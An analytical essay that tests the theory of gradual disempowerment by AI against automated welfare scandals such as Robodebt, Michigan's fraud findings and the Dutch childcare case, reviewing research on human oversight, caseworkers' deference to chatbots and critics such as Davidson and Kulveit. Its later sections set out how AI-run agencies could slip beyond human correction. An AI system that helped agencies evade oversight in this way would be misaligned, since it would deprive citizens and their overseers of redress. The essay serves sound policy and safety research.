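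Newspapers helped to end Michigan's automated findings within months, but Robodebt continued for almost three years despite bad press. Australian ministers could attack journalists more easily than they could dismiss the Federal Court.

Auditors and ombudsmen found strong evidence but could rarely make anyone act on it. The Dutch Ombudsman published three critical reports before most members of parliament took much notice. *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (Dedyaev, 2026) describes a similar failure in New York, where the unemployment agency said its controls had prevented more than $36 billion in fraud. When the state's auditor asked for proof, the agency could not document the figure and refused to hand over the data. The auditor could not compel the agency to comply, and a bill on the subject passed one chamber of the legislature but never got a vote in the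 other.

Michigan's governor won re-election in 2014, and Australia's government won in 2016 and 2019, while their automated systems were running. Few Michigan voters in 2014 could have known what the software was doing. Elections had more effect on what came later, including the Robodebt Royal Commission and Telangana's new ration cards.

"Legal pressure" is a better name than "democratic pressure" for what ended most of these systems, including Robodebt and those in Michigan and Arkansas. A lawsuit needs a claimant, a lawyer and an independent judge, and it can succeed even when most voters support the policy or have never heard of it. An elected majority can also cause the harm, as the Dutch parliament's unanimous vote for tougher rules shows. "Democratic pressure" better describes the inquiries and much of the compensation that followed. The two overlap, since the Arkansas courts relied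 on rules about public notice, which exist to give citizens a say.

Relying on legal pressure is risky because it depends on luck. Somebody has to find a lawyer and then keep the case going when the government offers to cancel her debt. Even a majority's anger can't produce such a litigant, and a small group of victims may wait years for one.

### Why reviewers don't correct the software

Letting assessors override the software is the obvious remedy, but Telangana's experience suggests that the power alone is not enough.

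*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 policies from around the world, more than half of them laws or bills. The policies rely on three kinds of safeguard, all of which Green considers weak.

| What the policy asks for | Number of policies | Green's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on decisions that software makes alone | 20 | An agency can escape the limits by having someone approve each result without examining it |
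| Human discretion over the decision | 14 | People are bad at telling when the software is wrong, so they often override it in the wrong cases |
| "Meaningful" human involvement | 7 | No policy defines "meaningful", and explanations of the software can make people trust it more even when it is wrong |

Green cites London police who judged facial recognition matches correct three times as often as they were. American judges made the opposite mistake, often overriding software's advice to release defendants, which kept more people in jail. Training reduces the tendency to defer to software but doesn't eliminate it.

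Human oversight can also protect the people who chose the system from blame. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed a sloppy investigation, although he had said that the software was wrong 96 per cent of the time. Green would require agencies to publish evidence that a proposed form of oversight works, and to win public approval, before they use the software.

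Much of Green's evidence concerns predictions, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime, which a reviewer can't check at the time. Many of the welfare errors were easier to catch. Kevin Grifka took his pay stubs to the agency's office in Michigan, and Bismillah Bee found the real owner of the car. An official doesn't need better judgment than the software to see that a payslip contradicts its output, but she does need time to look and the authority to act. So Green's findings are a stronger warning about risk scores, like the Dutch one, than about false debts.

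*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that comes closer to welfare work. In it, 125 caseworkers in Los Angeles each answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about food stamps, the American scheme that helps poor households buy food. Thirty-one of them worked alone and got 49 per cent right. The other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion with every question, and the researchers varied the suggestions' accuracy from 53 to 100 per cent. Caseworkers with the most accurate chatbots got 76 per cent right.

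Wrong chatbot suggestions made caseworkers much less accurate. On the questions that sometimes came with a wrong suggestion, caseworkers without a chatbot averaged 38 per cent, and a wrong suggestion lowered that by 18 percentage points. On the easiest of these questions, accuracy fell from 75 to about 30 per cent, so many caseworkers abandoned an answer they would probably have got right alone. They also had almost no idea how accurate their chatbot was. The correlation between its accuracy and their estimate of it was 0.04, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

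Yet the caseworkers also ignored good advice. On hard questions, those with a chatbot that was always correct still got only 65 per cent right. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compared cadets at the United States Military Academy with the general public, found that both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed wrong advice. Only 3.9 per cent of the cadets and 9.0 per cent of the public followed wrong advice.

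One experiment involved caseworkers who advise applicants for non-profit organisations, and the other involved cadets who were not doing welfare work, so neither involved officials deciding real claims. Still, the results give some support to the Australian government's worry that if aged-care assessors could override the formula freely, some would replace good decisions with bad ones. The results don't support having no override, because then nobody could correct even an obvious error.

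### When an override is scarce

A reviewer may also see an error and let it pass. *Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2026) treats a caseworker's overrides of the standard rule as a limited budget. She can make only so many before she runs out of places to offer or her manager objects, so each one she uses leaves fewer for later. In the model, she should use an override only if the benefit to the current client exceeds what she could expect to gain by saving it.

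Suppose she has one override for her next two cases. In half of all cases the rule already gives the best result, and in the other half an override would improve the client's welfare by 10 points on average. If she saves her override for the second case, she can expect it to gain

0.5 × 10 = 5 points.

She should therefore use it on the first client only if he would gain more than 5. If he would gain 4, she lets the decision stand even though she knows it is wrong for him. An observer could not tell her apart from a caseworker who trusts the rule or never read the file.

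The researchers compared the model with records from homelessness services in St. Louis. When people moved out and places opened up in an intervention, caseworkers shifted their overrides towards it. They also departed from the usual rule more often on Mondays and early in the financial year, though staffing could explain that. The researchers reconstructed this rule from past decisions, so the records don't show how staff respond to a recommendation on a screen.

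Telangana requires reasons and evidence for every correction, which is a sensible guard against bribery but takes up officials' time. An agency that wants officials to correct errors has to give them that time, which is hard to reconcile with automating to save on staff.

### Discretion written into software

Dedyaev calls judgment that an agency has written into a system's rules "encoded discretion". A front-line official can soften a rule for one person, but someone has to redesign the software to soften a rule written into it. For much the same reason, Australia needed a separate priority pathway for people with motor neurone disease.

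Dedyaev takes this point from earlier writers, including Lipsky, and doesn't measure it. The study itself uses 52 documents to examine whether six American state and county systems came to help people or to police them. It finds that systems drift towards policing because governments can count money saved and fraud detected, but can't easily count the hardship they prevented. Dedyaev compares this to a ratchet, which turns easily in one direction and resists turning back. Michigan started its automated fraud findings with one administrative decision, but undoing them took nine years and a $20 million settlement.

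The nine years are the time it took to repair the harm, not the time it took to stop the system. Dedyaev also describes Michigan's software as a product of the pandemic, although it started in 2013. One person coded all the cases for the study. The ratchet is better treated as a hypothesis than as a tested result.

The evidence for Dedyaev's argument is mixed. Australia's employment department stopped unlawful cancellations without waiting for a court, which is more than Dedyaev would expect, but the penalties came back two years later. In Washington state, legislators twice passed ordinary laws that strengthened a system for helping young people who leave foster care. Dedyaev also found no drift in Los Angeles County, where similar software looks for people at risk of becoming homeless. If it makes a mistake, someone may get help they didn't need and the county pays for the error, whereas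 in Michigan the claimant paid. The government decides before launch who will pay for mistakes, and that decision may matter more than whether a person approves each result.

### How people react to a welfare office that depends on AI

Losing influence over a government is different from feeling that one has lost it. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, studied this feeling in a survey experiment on 1,198 people in the United Kingdom. The sample matched the population on sex, age and political affiliation, but the participants came from a paid online panel rather than a random sample of the public.

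Each person read three imaginary scenarios, about tax, welfare and bail. For each, the researchers chose at random whether human officials or an AI system did the work. Some AI scenarios mentioned only benefits, such as welfare decisions that took days instead of weeks, while others also mentioned a problem.

In one welfare scenario, the agency has laid off many of its officials. The AI then makes systematic errors with self-employed people whose income is irregular, and the remaining staff don't have the expertise to find out why. The agency can't return to human assessment because it has lost the people and their experience. In another, supervisors officially approve every decision but don't read most of them, and the AI also handles the first stage of any appeal. In a third, nobody outside the manufacturer understands how the software works.

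Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how much they trusted the government and how strongly they felt that the country was losing control over important decisions.

| | Human officials | AI with benefits only | AI the agency can't work without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, all scenarios | 3.2 | 3.7 | 2.7 |
| Loss of control, all scenarios | 4.1 | 4.5 | 5.4 |
| Trust, welfare only | 3.0 | 3.6 | 2.7 |
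| Loss of control, welfare only | 4.2 | 4.5 | 5.4 |

Across all the scenarios, faster service raised trust but also made people feel less in control. When participants read that the agency depended on its AI, the share who felt a loss of control rose from 45 to 82 per cent. The other two problems had similar effects. For welfare alone, reading about dependency clearly made people feel much less in control, but trust fell so little that the drop could be due to chance.

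The survey measured perceptions, so it can't establish that a real agency has lost control of anything. Participants read scenarios in which the staff had lost their expertise, then reported how they felt about it. The comparison was also uneven, because the human welfare office in the survey was slow and inconsistent, but participants never read about one that ignored appeals or could not explain its decisions. Some of the reaction may therefore be to a bad welfare office rather than to AI. Trust rose when people heard only about the benefits, which suggests that voters may welcome systems like these until someone exposes their faults.

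### Systems that never became scandals

The table includes only systems that somebody exposed, so it makes correction look more common than it is. Five of the seven (71 per cent) stopped at least temporarily. If another 14 equally harmful systems exist unnoticed, and none has stopped, the true figure is 5 out of 21, or 24 per cent. Nobody knows how many hidden cases there are, so nobody can calculate how often democracies correct this kind of error.

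Dedyaev acknowledges the same bias, because conflict produces documents that quiet changes don't. In one of the study's quieter cases, Illinois expanded a scheme in which an algorithm picks a health plan for people on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for those on low incomes, if they don't choose one themselves. The choice becomes fixed after 90 days. The scheme grew to cover about 80 per cent of the state's recipients with almost no outside pressure. That doesn't prove it harmed anyone, but few people would have been looking for harm if it had.

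Scandals also give a misleading picture of automation, because successful systems attract less attention. Engstrom wants researchers to study a much wider range of government software.

One of the best studies of a successful system comes from child protection in the United States. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial on 4,681 cases in which teams of social workers decided whether to investigate a report of abuse or neglect. For randomly selected families, the team could look up a score from 1 to 20 that predicted the child's risk of removal to foster care. Children in those families had 21 per cent fewer hospital admissions for injuries than children in the other families, although the teams investigated no more families overall.

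The workers kept full discretion and didn't simply investigate the children with the highest scores. Notes from their discussions suggest that the tool saved them from searching through old records, so they could concentrate on what had changed in the family. Grimon and Mills had to simulate a comparison with the algorithm working alone because the law ruled out a real one, but they estimate that teams with the score did better.

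This is a serious counterexample to Green's pessimism about oversight, but the conditions were unusually good. About five people discussed each case, they had information that the software lacked, and they understood what the score was based on. A lone official in Telangana, handed a match produced by a secret formula, had none of these advantages.

Welfare agencies also do great harm without an automation scandal. *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (2026) cites estimates that 44 per cent of food-stamp denials in the United States are incorrect, as are 20 to 40 per cent of decisions in the federal system for compensating injured workers. In 2017, injured veterans were waiting five to seven years for an appeal over disability benefits, and an estimated 7 per cent of them died before their appeal ended. These figures don't isolate human error, since the agencies use computers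 too, and an incorrect denial may mean that the agency followed a faulty procedure, not that the family was eligible. Even so, they describe a service much less reliable than the human one that the scandals can make people imagine.

Human errors are also harder than automated ones to expose and correct in bulk. Michigan and Australia could correct thousands of mistakes at once because a single rule had caused most of them. Engstrom reports that some of the judges who decide American disability claims approve 10 per cent of them and others 90 per cent. A claimant who draws a strict judge may be denied benefits that another judge would have granted, and there is no single formula for a court to strike down. The Social Security Administration has responded partly with more automation, including software that checks judges' draft decisions for mistakes.

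## Whether these cases are gradual disempowerment

Nobody appears to have published a full comparison of welfare scandals with gradual disempowerment. The original paper on gradual disempowerment, by Kulveit and colleagues, briefly cites Lipsky's work on front-line officials to explain what keeps states responsive to people. Niu comes closer in a short passage on Robodebt, arguing that automation hid the scheme's effects from the Cabinet. A fuller comparison has to combine predictions about AI with evidence that courts and inquiries gathered for other reasons.

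The case for calling the scandals precedents needs five premises.

1. Officials who could use their own judgment tied the state to its citizens.
2. Software removed that judgment from decisions about individual people.
3. Appeals and reviews continued, but they could no longer correct the system.
4. Pressure to cut costs was enough to cause this, without anyone wishing to harm claimants.
5. More capable AI will do the same in many other parts of the state.

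If all five hold, welfare agencies have already gone through, on a small scale, what the theory predicts for whole states.

### Did officials' judgment protect people?

Kulveit and colleagues argue that human officials keep a state "at least somewhat tethered to human needs", and they think this accounts for most of the state's alignment with the people it governs. Several welfare cases fit the first claim. Arkansas nurses had allowed Tammy Dobbs far more help than the formula did, and Michigan's consultants complained that staff were too reluctant to accuse people of fraud. The Dutch case doesn't fit well, because officials there searched for suspects by nationality and labelled parents fraudsters over minor errors. Nobody has measured how much officials' discretion protected people overall, so the claim that it accounts for most of the alignment is still a guess.

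Officials also restrain a state only if some of them refuse to cooperate. Robodebt needed managers, call-centre workers, lawyers and debt collectors. Some staff objected and some left, but enough carried on to keep the scheme running for about four years. In theory, the government's dependence on these people gave them leverage, but they hardly used it, perhaps because anyone who refused risked losing their job and could not have stopped the scheme alone.

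### What software removed and what it left

Software replaced officials' judgment most clearly in Arkansas and Robodebt. The Star's *Australian Robodebt scandal shows the risk of rule by algorithm* (2022) reports that Nathan Kearney, a musician who received a debt letter in 2016, could not reach a human being in government to correct the mistake, and that his ordeal lasted five years. In Telangana and the Netherlands, though, officials kept the power to disagree with the software, so the premise is true of some cases but mostly false of one of the best known.

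There is better evidence that reviews continued formally but lost their effect, though software was not always the cause. In Australia's aged-care system, a delegate signs a result she cannot change. Dedyaev warns that a reviewer in that position may end up legitimising the software's output instead of correcting it, and cites legal scholars who argue that automation weakens procedural safeguards unless someone deliberately designs them back in. Robodebt's tribunal, by contrast, kept all its legal power, but the government applied each ruling only to the case in question. Dutch judges had the power to reduce repayments but for years chose not to.

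### Cheaper, more consistent and less likely to refuse

Kulveit and colleagues list three incentives for states to automate, and two of them appear in the welfare cases.

| Incentive | How it works in the theory | Evidence in the welfare cases |
|---|---|---|
| Competition between states | Countries that rely on people fall behind countries that rely on AI | None |
| Administrative efficiency | AI is faster, more consistent and eventually cheaper than officials | Robodebt's savings target; the Australian government's defence of its aged-care formula |
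| Control over the bureaucracy | AI does not take bribes or challenge orders out of personal conviction | Telangana's anti-corruption argument; the advice to Michigan about reluctant staff |

The missing incentive matters because the theory relies on competition to explain why people who see the danger can't avoid it. A country that keeps human soldiers might lose a war to one that doesn't. But if Centrelink had kept its compliance officers on the work, no rival agency would have taken its place. Robodebt also cost the government more than the original package was supposed to save, so not automating would have been cheaper. Ministers compete for votes by promising to control spending, but they have other ways to do that.

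An opinion piece in Crikey blames Robodebt on "a human hunger for cost-efficiency". This probably explains why officials proposed the scheme, but not why they misled the Ombudsman about its legality. Robodebt could have started without anyone meaning harm, but it would probably have ended much sooner without the deception. Aged care is a better example of harm without malice. The government reasonably wanted similar people to receive similar help, but the resulting formula can leave someone with too little care and no official able to increase it.

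### From welfare to the rest of the state

Past scandals can't confirm the forecast that AI will spread this to other parts of the state, but they can show whether a scandal makes a government more careful. A commentary from the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) notes that Australia's prime minister called Robodebt "a gross betrayal and a human tragedy", and calls it "baffling" that the disability bill would then allow automated decisions with so few safeguards. In *Did we learn nothing from robodebt?*, Georgia van Toorn (2025) accuses the government of "institutional amnesia".

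The government seems to have remembered Robodebt well enough to avoid repeating its legal mistake. The health department had a prepared answer to comparisons with the scandal, and the government put its new budget method into law, which Robodebt's designers had failed to do with theirs. Even so, we can infer little about a country's police or army from automation in its welfare system. Entitlement to a benefit often depends on income and other facts that an agency can record as numbers, while much other government work does not depend on such facts.

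The software in these cases was too simple to do most of an official's job. Kulveit and colleagues use the example of a calculator, which does arithmetic but still needs someone who understands when to use it, and they expect AI to do both. Models in 2026 can increasingly read a payslip, question a claimant and draft a reasoned decision, which could make welfare errors both rarer and harder to correct. A model might detect that a woman's pay stopped in December, or take account of what an assessor wrote in a free-text box. But an agency using such a model could run with hardly any staff, and would then lose the kind of staff who warned their managers in Michigan or told the Robodebt inquiry what had happened. Courts might also find it harder to intervene. Income averaging was a rule that a judge could understand and reject, but a model that decides each case separately might treat a group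 badly without any written rule to strike down. These are inferences from how the older systems failed, since none of the scandals involved such a model.

### Ministers who could have stopped it

The rival reading is that ordinary politics is enough to explain the scandals. Jacobin's *AI Is Being Used to Attack the Working Poor* (2023) describes the arrival of algorithms in Australian politics as "less apocalyptic and more business-as-usual", and says that the Liberal Party and senior public servants designed Robodebt. People in charge could stop these systems. The head of Michigan's agency had the automated fraud findings switched off, and an Australian minister's announcement ended debts based solely on averaging.

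A minister's approval of a change doesn't rule out gradual disempowerment. Kulveit and colleagues include "explicit policy decisions which remove humans from certain critical processes" among the ways people might disappear from government, and the Australian government's removal of the aged-care override was such a decision. But if every such decision counted, the theory would be hard to distinguish from an ordinary argument about staffing. Under the theory, the change must also become very difficult to reverse. Michigan returned fraud findings to trained staff, and the Dutch government gave a personal case handler to each parent who applied for compensation. Both had to spend money and time on this, but they were still able to do it.

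Niu makes the stronger claim that Robodebt filtered out "the noise of human suffering" before it reached the Cabinet. On this account, the government persisted with the policy long after complaints would have overwhelmed a manual bureaucracy. This is partly plausible, because if compliance officers had still handled each file, they would have heard many of the complaints themselves. But ministers heard about the complaints anyway, from newspapers and welfare charities, and they attacked the critics instead of ordering a proper investigation.

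### People the state can do without

A more basic objection is that these cases lacked the central condition of gradual disempowerment, which is that the state needs its people less and less. Australia, the Netherlands and Michigan relied on their citizens' work and taxes throughout these scandals, and the politicians in charge needed their votes. The harm therefore can't have come from governments needing people less in general.

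One possible reply is that a state needs some people less than others. On this view, people who live on benefits already have only weak implicit control over the state, and AI would put everyone else in their position. This is an inference from the cases, not a published argument. It extends to today's welfare claimants a comment from the online discussion of Tom Davidson's *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a critique of the theory. The commenter, describing a future in which nobody earns wages, pointed out that someone who loses their savings but can still work won't starve, whereas a pensioner who loses a pension might.

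The reply fits the cases poorly. Dutch parents could claim childcare benefit only if they worked or studied, so the state had good reason to value their labour, yet they waited about seven years for the highest administrative court to change its position. Robodebt's victims had also earned wages, since the software averaged their employers' pay records. Older Australians who need care at home are much less likely to work, but within eight months of the launch a Senate majority supported restoring human judgment. If economic usefulness were the main protection, the older Australians should have waited longest. Votes, relatives and well-organised charities seem to have mattered more.

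A state might need workers in general and still be able to ruin a few thousand of them without a noticeable loss. With that qualification, the reply still holds for the Dutch parents, but the qualification would be equally true of a state that had never automated anything.

### Institutions that failed people before AI

Some writers think that people were losing influence to institutions well before AI. A 2026 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *preconditions of gradual disempowerment*, disputes the theory's starting claim that societal systems are "fairly aligned" with what people want. It cites research by Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page on 1,779 American policy issues between 1981 and 2002, which found that when most citizens disagreed with economic elites or organised interests, they generally lost. The essay's author is new to AI safety and presents it as a synthesis of other people's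 work. Still, it raises a fair question about whether the human system that software replaced in the welfare cases had been serving claimants.

*human empowerment in an ai society*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, attributes part of the problem to standardisation. Fixed procedures are cheap and reliable because they leave little room for judgment, but they fail people whom the standard solution doesn't suit. The author worries that AI could run large bureaucracies in which nobody can step in. But the Dutch all-or-nothing rule was already a harmful fixed procedure, and a clerk could have applied it by hand.

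Philip Alston, the United Nations expert on extreme poverty, used language similar to that of gradual disempowerment in 2019, without any theory of AI taking over. *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (2025) quotes his warning that the welfare state was "gradually disappearing behind a webpage and an algorithm". Alston wanted states to look for technology that improves welfare instead of technology that detects fraud, advice that makes sense only if governments still choose what their software is for.

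In an online exchange, a critic raised a related objection to the theory, that AI would continue an older trend of bureaucracies and corporations disempowering people. One of the paper's authors replied that bureaucracies run on humans, so they can do only what people can think of and are willing to carry out. Front-line officials are an example of that limit.

Michigan's case shows that the limit exists but can be loose. Its staff were reluctant to find fraud, yet their findings rose almost fourfold between 2009 and 2012. The software later produced a smaller proportional increase, though it added a larger number of findings.

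### The people who corrected the systems

Courts and parliaments did act, which counts against the claim that explicit control is failing. *Beyond Explanation* (2026), a paper on people's rights to evidence about algorithms, rates government-benefit disputes on access and on whether the outcome was "achieved". It lists full access and an achieved outcome for Robodebt, Arkansas, the Dutch childcare scandal, SyRI, Michigan's Bauserman case, a 2016 dispute over Medicaid in Idaho, and a child-welfare system that Oregon discontinued in 2022. In Indiana, where there was no access, a challenge to automated welfare failed.

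This suggests that challengers do well when they can see the evidence, but they can also gain access to evidence because they have already succeeded. The Robodebt Royal Commission, for example, obtained its documents years after the scheme had stopped. The success in Michigan was also limited, since most people who had received fraud findings got no share of the settlement.

The usual reply to this optimism is that correction depended on people whom AI may also replace. Kulveit and colleagues make part of this argument when they write that people can question human officials and hold them to account, whereas AI decisions may be too complex to review without still more AI. The rest is an inference from the scandals, in which judges, lawyers and reporters did most of the correcting. Automating courts or newsrooms as thoroughly as debt notices would leave fewer such people.

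Insiders support this answer less than they first appear to, because neither Sandra Palmen in the Netherlands nor Stephen Geskey in Michigan changed the policy by warning against it. Palmen's memo in favour of compensation became important only years later. Software can also leave records, perhaps better ones, if outsiders have a right to see them, but it is less clear that software would write a memo telling its owner to pay compensation.

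### Resistance and the time it takes

Petr Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026) that theories of gradual disempowerment include only positive feedback, in which each loss of influence makes the next more likely. They leave out negative feedback, in which harm provokes resistance that slows or reverses the change. His historical examples include the Luddites, English textile workers who destroyed power looms in 1811 and 1812. More recently, American screenwriters went on strike in 2023, partly over AI. Jedlička also borrows a metaphor from the history of warfare, in which technology opens a door but people decide whether to go through it.

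The aged care case is good evidence for his view. The Senate and the Ombudsman both reacted within a year, much sooner than Robodebt's critics got results. This suggests that negative feedback can get faster with practice.

However, governments can also learn from resistance to one system how to build another that is harder to resist. Australia's disability law will close off the kind of tribunal ruling that Carney gave against Robodebt. Jedlička doesn't discuss these cases, but they point to a complication for his argument.

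His caveats also bring him closer to the theory than his criticism suggests. He warns against survivorship bias, the mistake of trusting societies to correct themselves because ours has managed so far. He accepts that events could follow the path of gradual disempowerment for a long time before sudden unrest interrupts them, and that a government might delay change for decades by suppressing the unrest. The Dutch scandal somewhat resembled this pattern on a small scale. Little changed for parents for years, and then the whole cabinet resigned.

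Jedlička expects countries to diverge because their institutions differ, and thinks the theory of gradual disempowerment wrongly assumes that they will all develop in much the same way. Michigan and Australia both averaged people's income, but Australia's Robodebt lasted about twice as long as Michigan's system, even though Australia had good institutions on paper, including free appeals to an independent tribunal.

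### Can people respond as the harms appear?

Davidson thinks much of the work on gradual disempowerment can wait, because gradual harms give people time to understand the problem and respond, with powerful AI to help them. An AI takeover, or a coup that uses AI, might leave no time to react once the danger was obvious. He calls his notes "very rough" and wrote them after a couple of days with the paper, but his argument is one of the most practical objections to it.

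The welfare cases show that people can respond, and also how long they take. The five systems that stopped did so after about 3.4 years on average. Suppose a government introduces one harmful system a year and each runs for that long. Once the numbers settle, the systems running at any time equal the yearly rate multiplied by the average duration:

1 × 3.4 = 3.4 systems.

If better AI lets the government introduce ten a year, and correction takes just as long, the number rises to 34. The rates are invented, and the average leaves out systems that nobody has stopped. But the calculation shows that Davidson's argument requires correction to speed up roughly as much as automation does.

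AI could help people challenge these decisions. Davidson suggests that everyone might have an AI that represents their political interests. By extension, a claimant's assistant could have drafted a Robodebt victim's appeal and shown her how averaging produced her debt. Cheap legal help might have led to a test case years earlier. The same assistant would do much less for an aged-care applicant whose answers are all accurate, because the reviewer can't change the formula's result, however good her letter is.

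Davidson also hopes that truthful AI advisers would warn leaders before a disaster. One commenter in the discussion asks why political leaders so often appoint or listen to bad advisers now. The problem looks worse in Robodebt, because officials had good legal advice and didn't act on it. They could have ignored an AI adviser in the same way.

### Who ends up with the power

Davidson mainly disagrees about who would lose power. He accepts that states will have less reason to serve citizens whose work they don't need, but he expects power to pass to a fairly small group of capital owners, business executives and government officials, who would have strong reasons to keep it. He thinks everyone could lose power even if AI did what its developers wanted, but guesses that this is a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

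The welfare cases mostly support him. Claimants and front-line officials lost influence, while governments gained money or control over spending, at least for a while. After Australia's government removed the assessors' override, more depended on the minister than before. No minister clearly lost power to software in any of the scandals.

He also doubts that handing decisions to AI is necessarily bad, since people are often selfish and incompetent and a well-aligned system might do better. People who have waited years for a disability appeal may agree. But the aged-care formula does roughly what the government wants, and some older people still get less help than their assessors think they need. A system that follows its owner's wishes can still serve the people whose cases it decides badly, so it matters a great deal whose wishes it follows.

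Jan Kulveit replied to Davidson that people can keep formal power after losing real power. Britain's tax office, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, descends from bodies that have collected customs since about the 13th century. Early kings had a large say in what these bodies collected and how the money was spent, but the present king has almost none. Kulveit expects institutions to align AI with their own interests, leaving the people nominally in charge to approve what the AI produces. He thinks the state and its citizens would resist if governments instead aligned AI with one leader.

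Davidson asked why officeholders wouldn't foresee this and change the AI's goals. Another participant objected that people had noticed English kings losing their power, since Charles I was executed and James II overthrown after they defied Parliament.

An aged-care delegate resembles Kulveit's modern king in that she formally makes a decision she can't change. The officials who wrote the formula's rules are not in this position, and neither is the minister, who could ask parliament to restore the override. Formal power has separated from real power near the bottom of the agency, where Davidson readily accepts that this can happen. At the top, the nearest example is Sharon Moffett-Massey, who testified that she had known of no real problems with Michigan's fraud software while she ran the agency that used it. But she still had the power to have it switched off, and she used it in August 2015.
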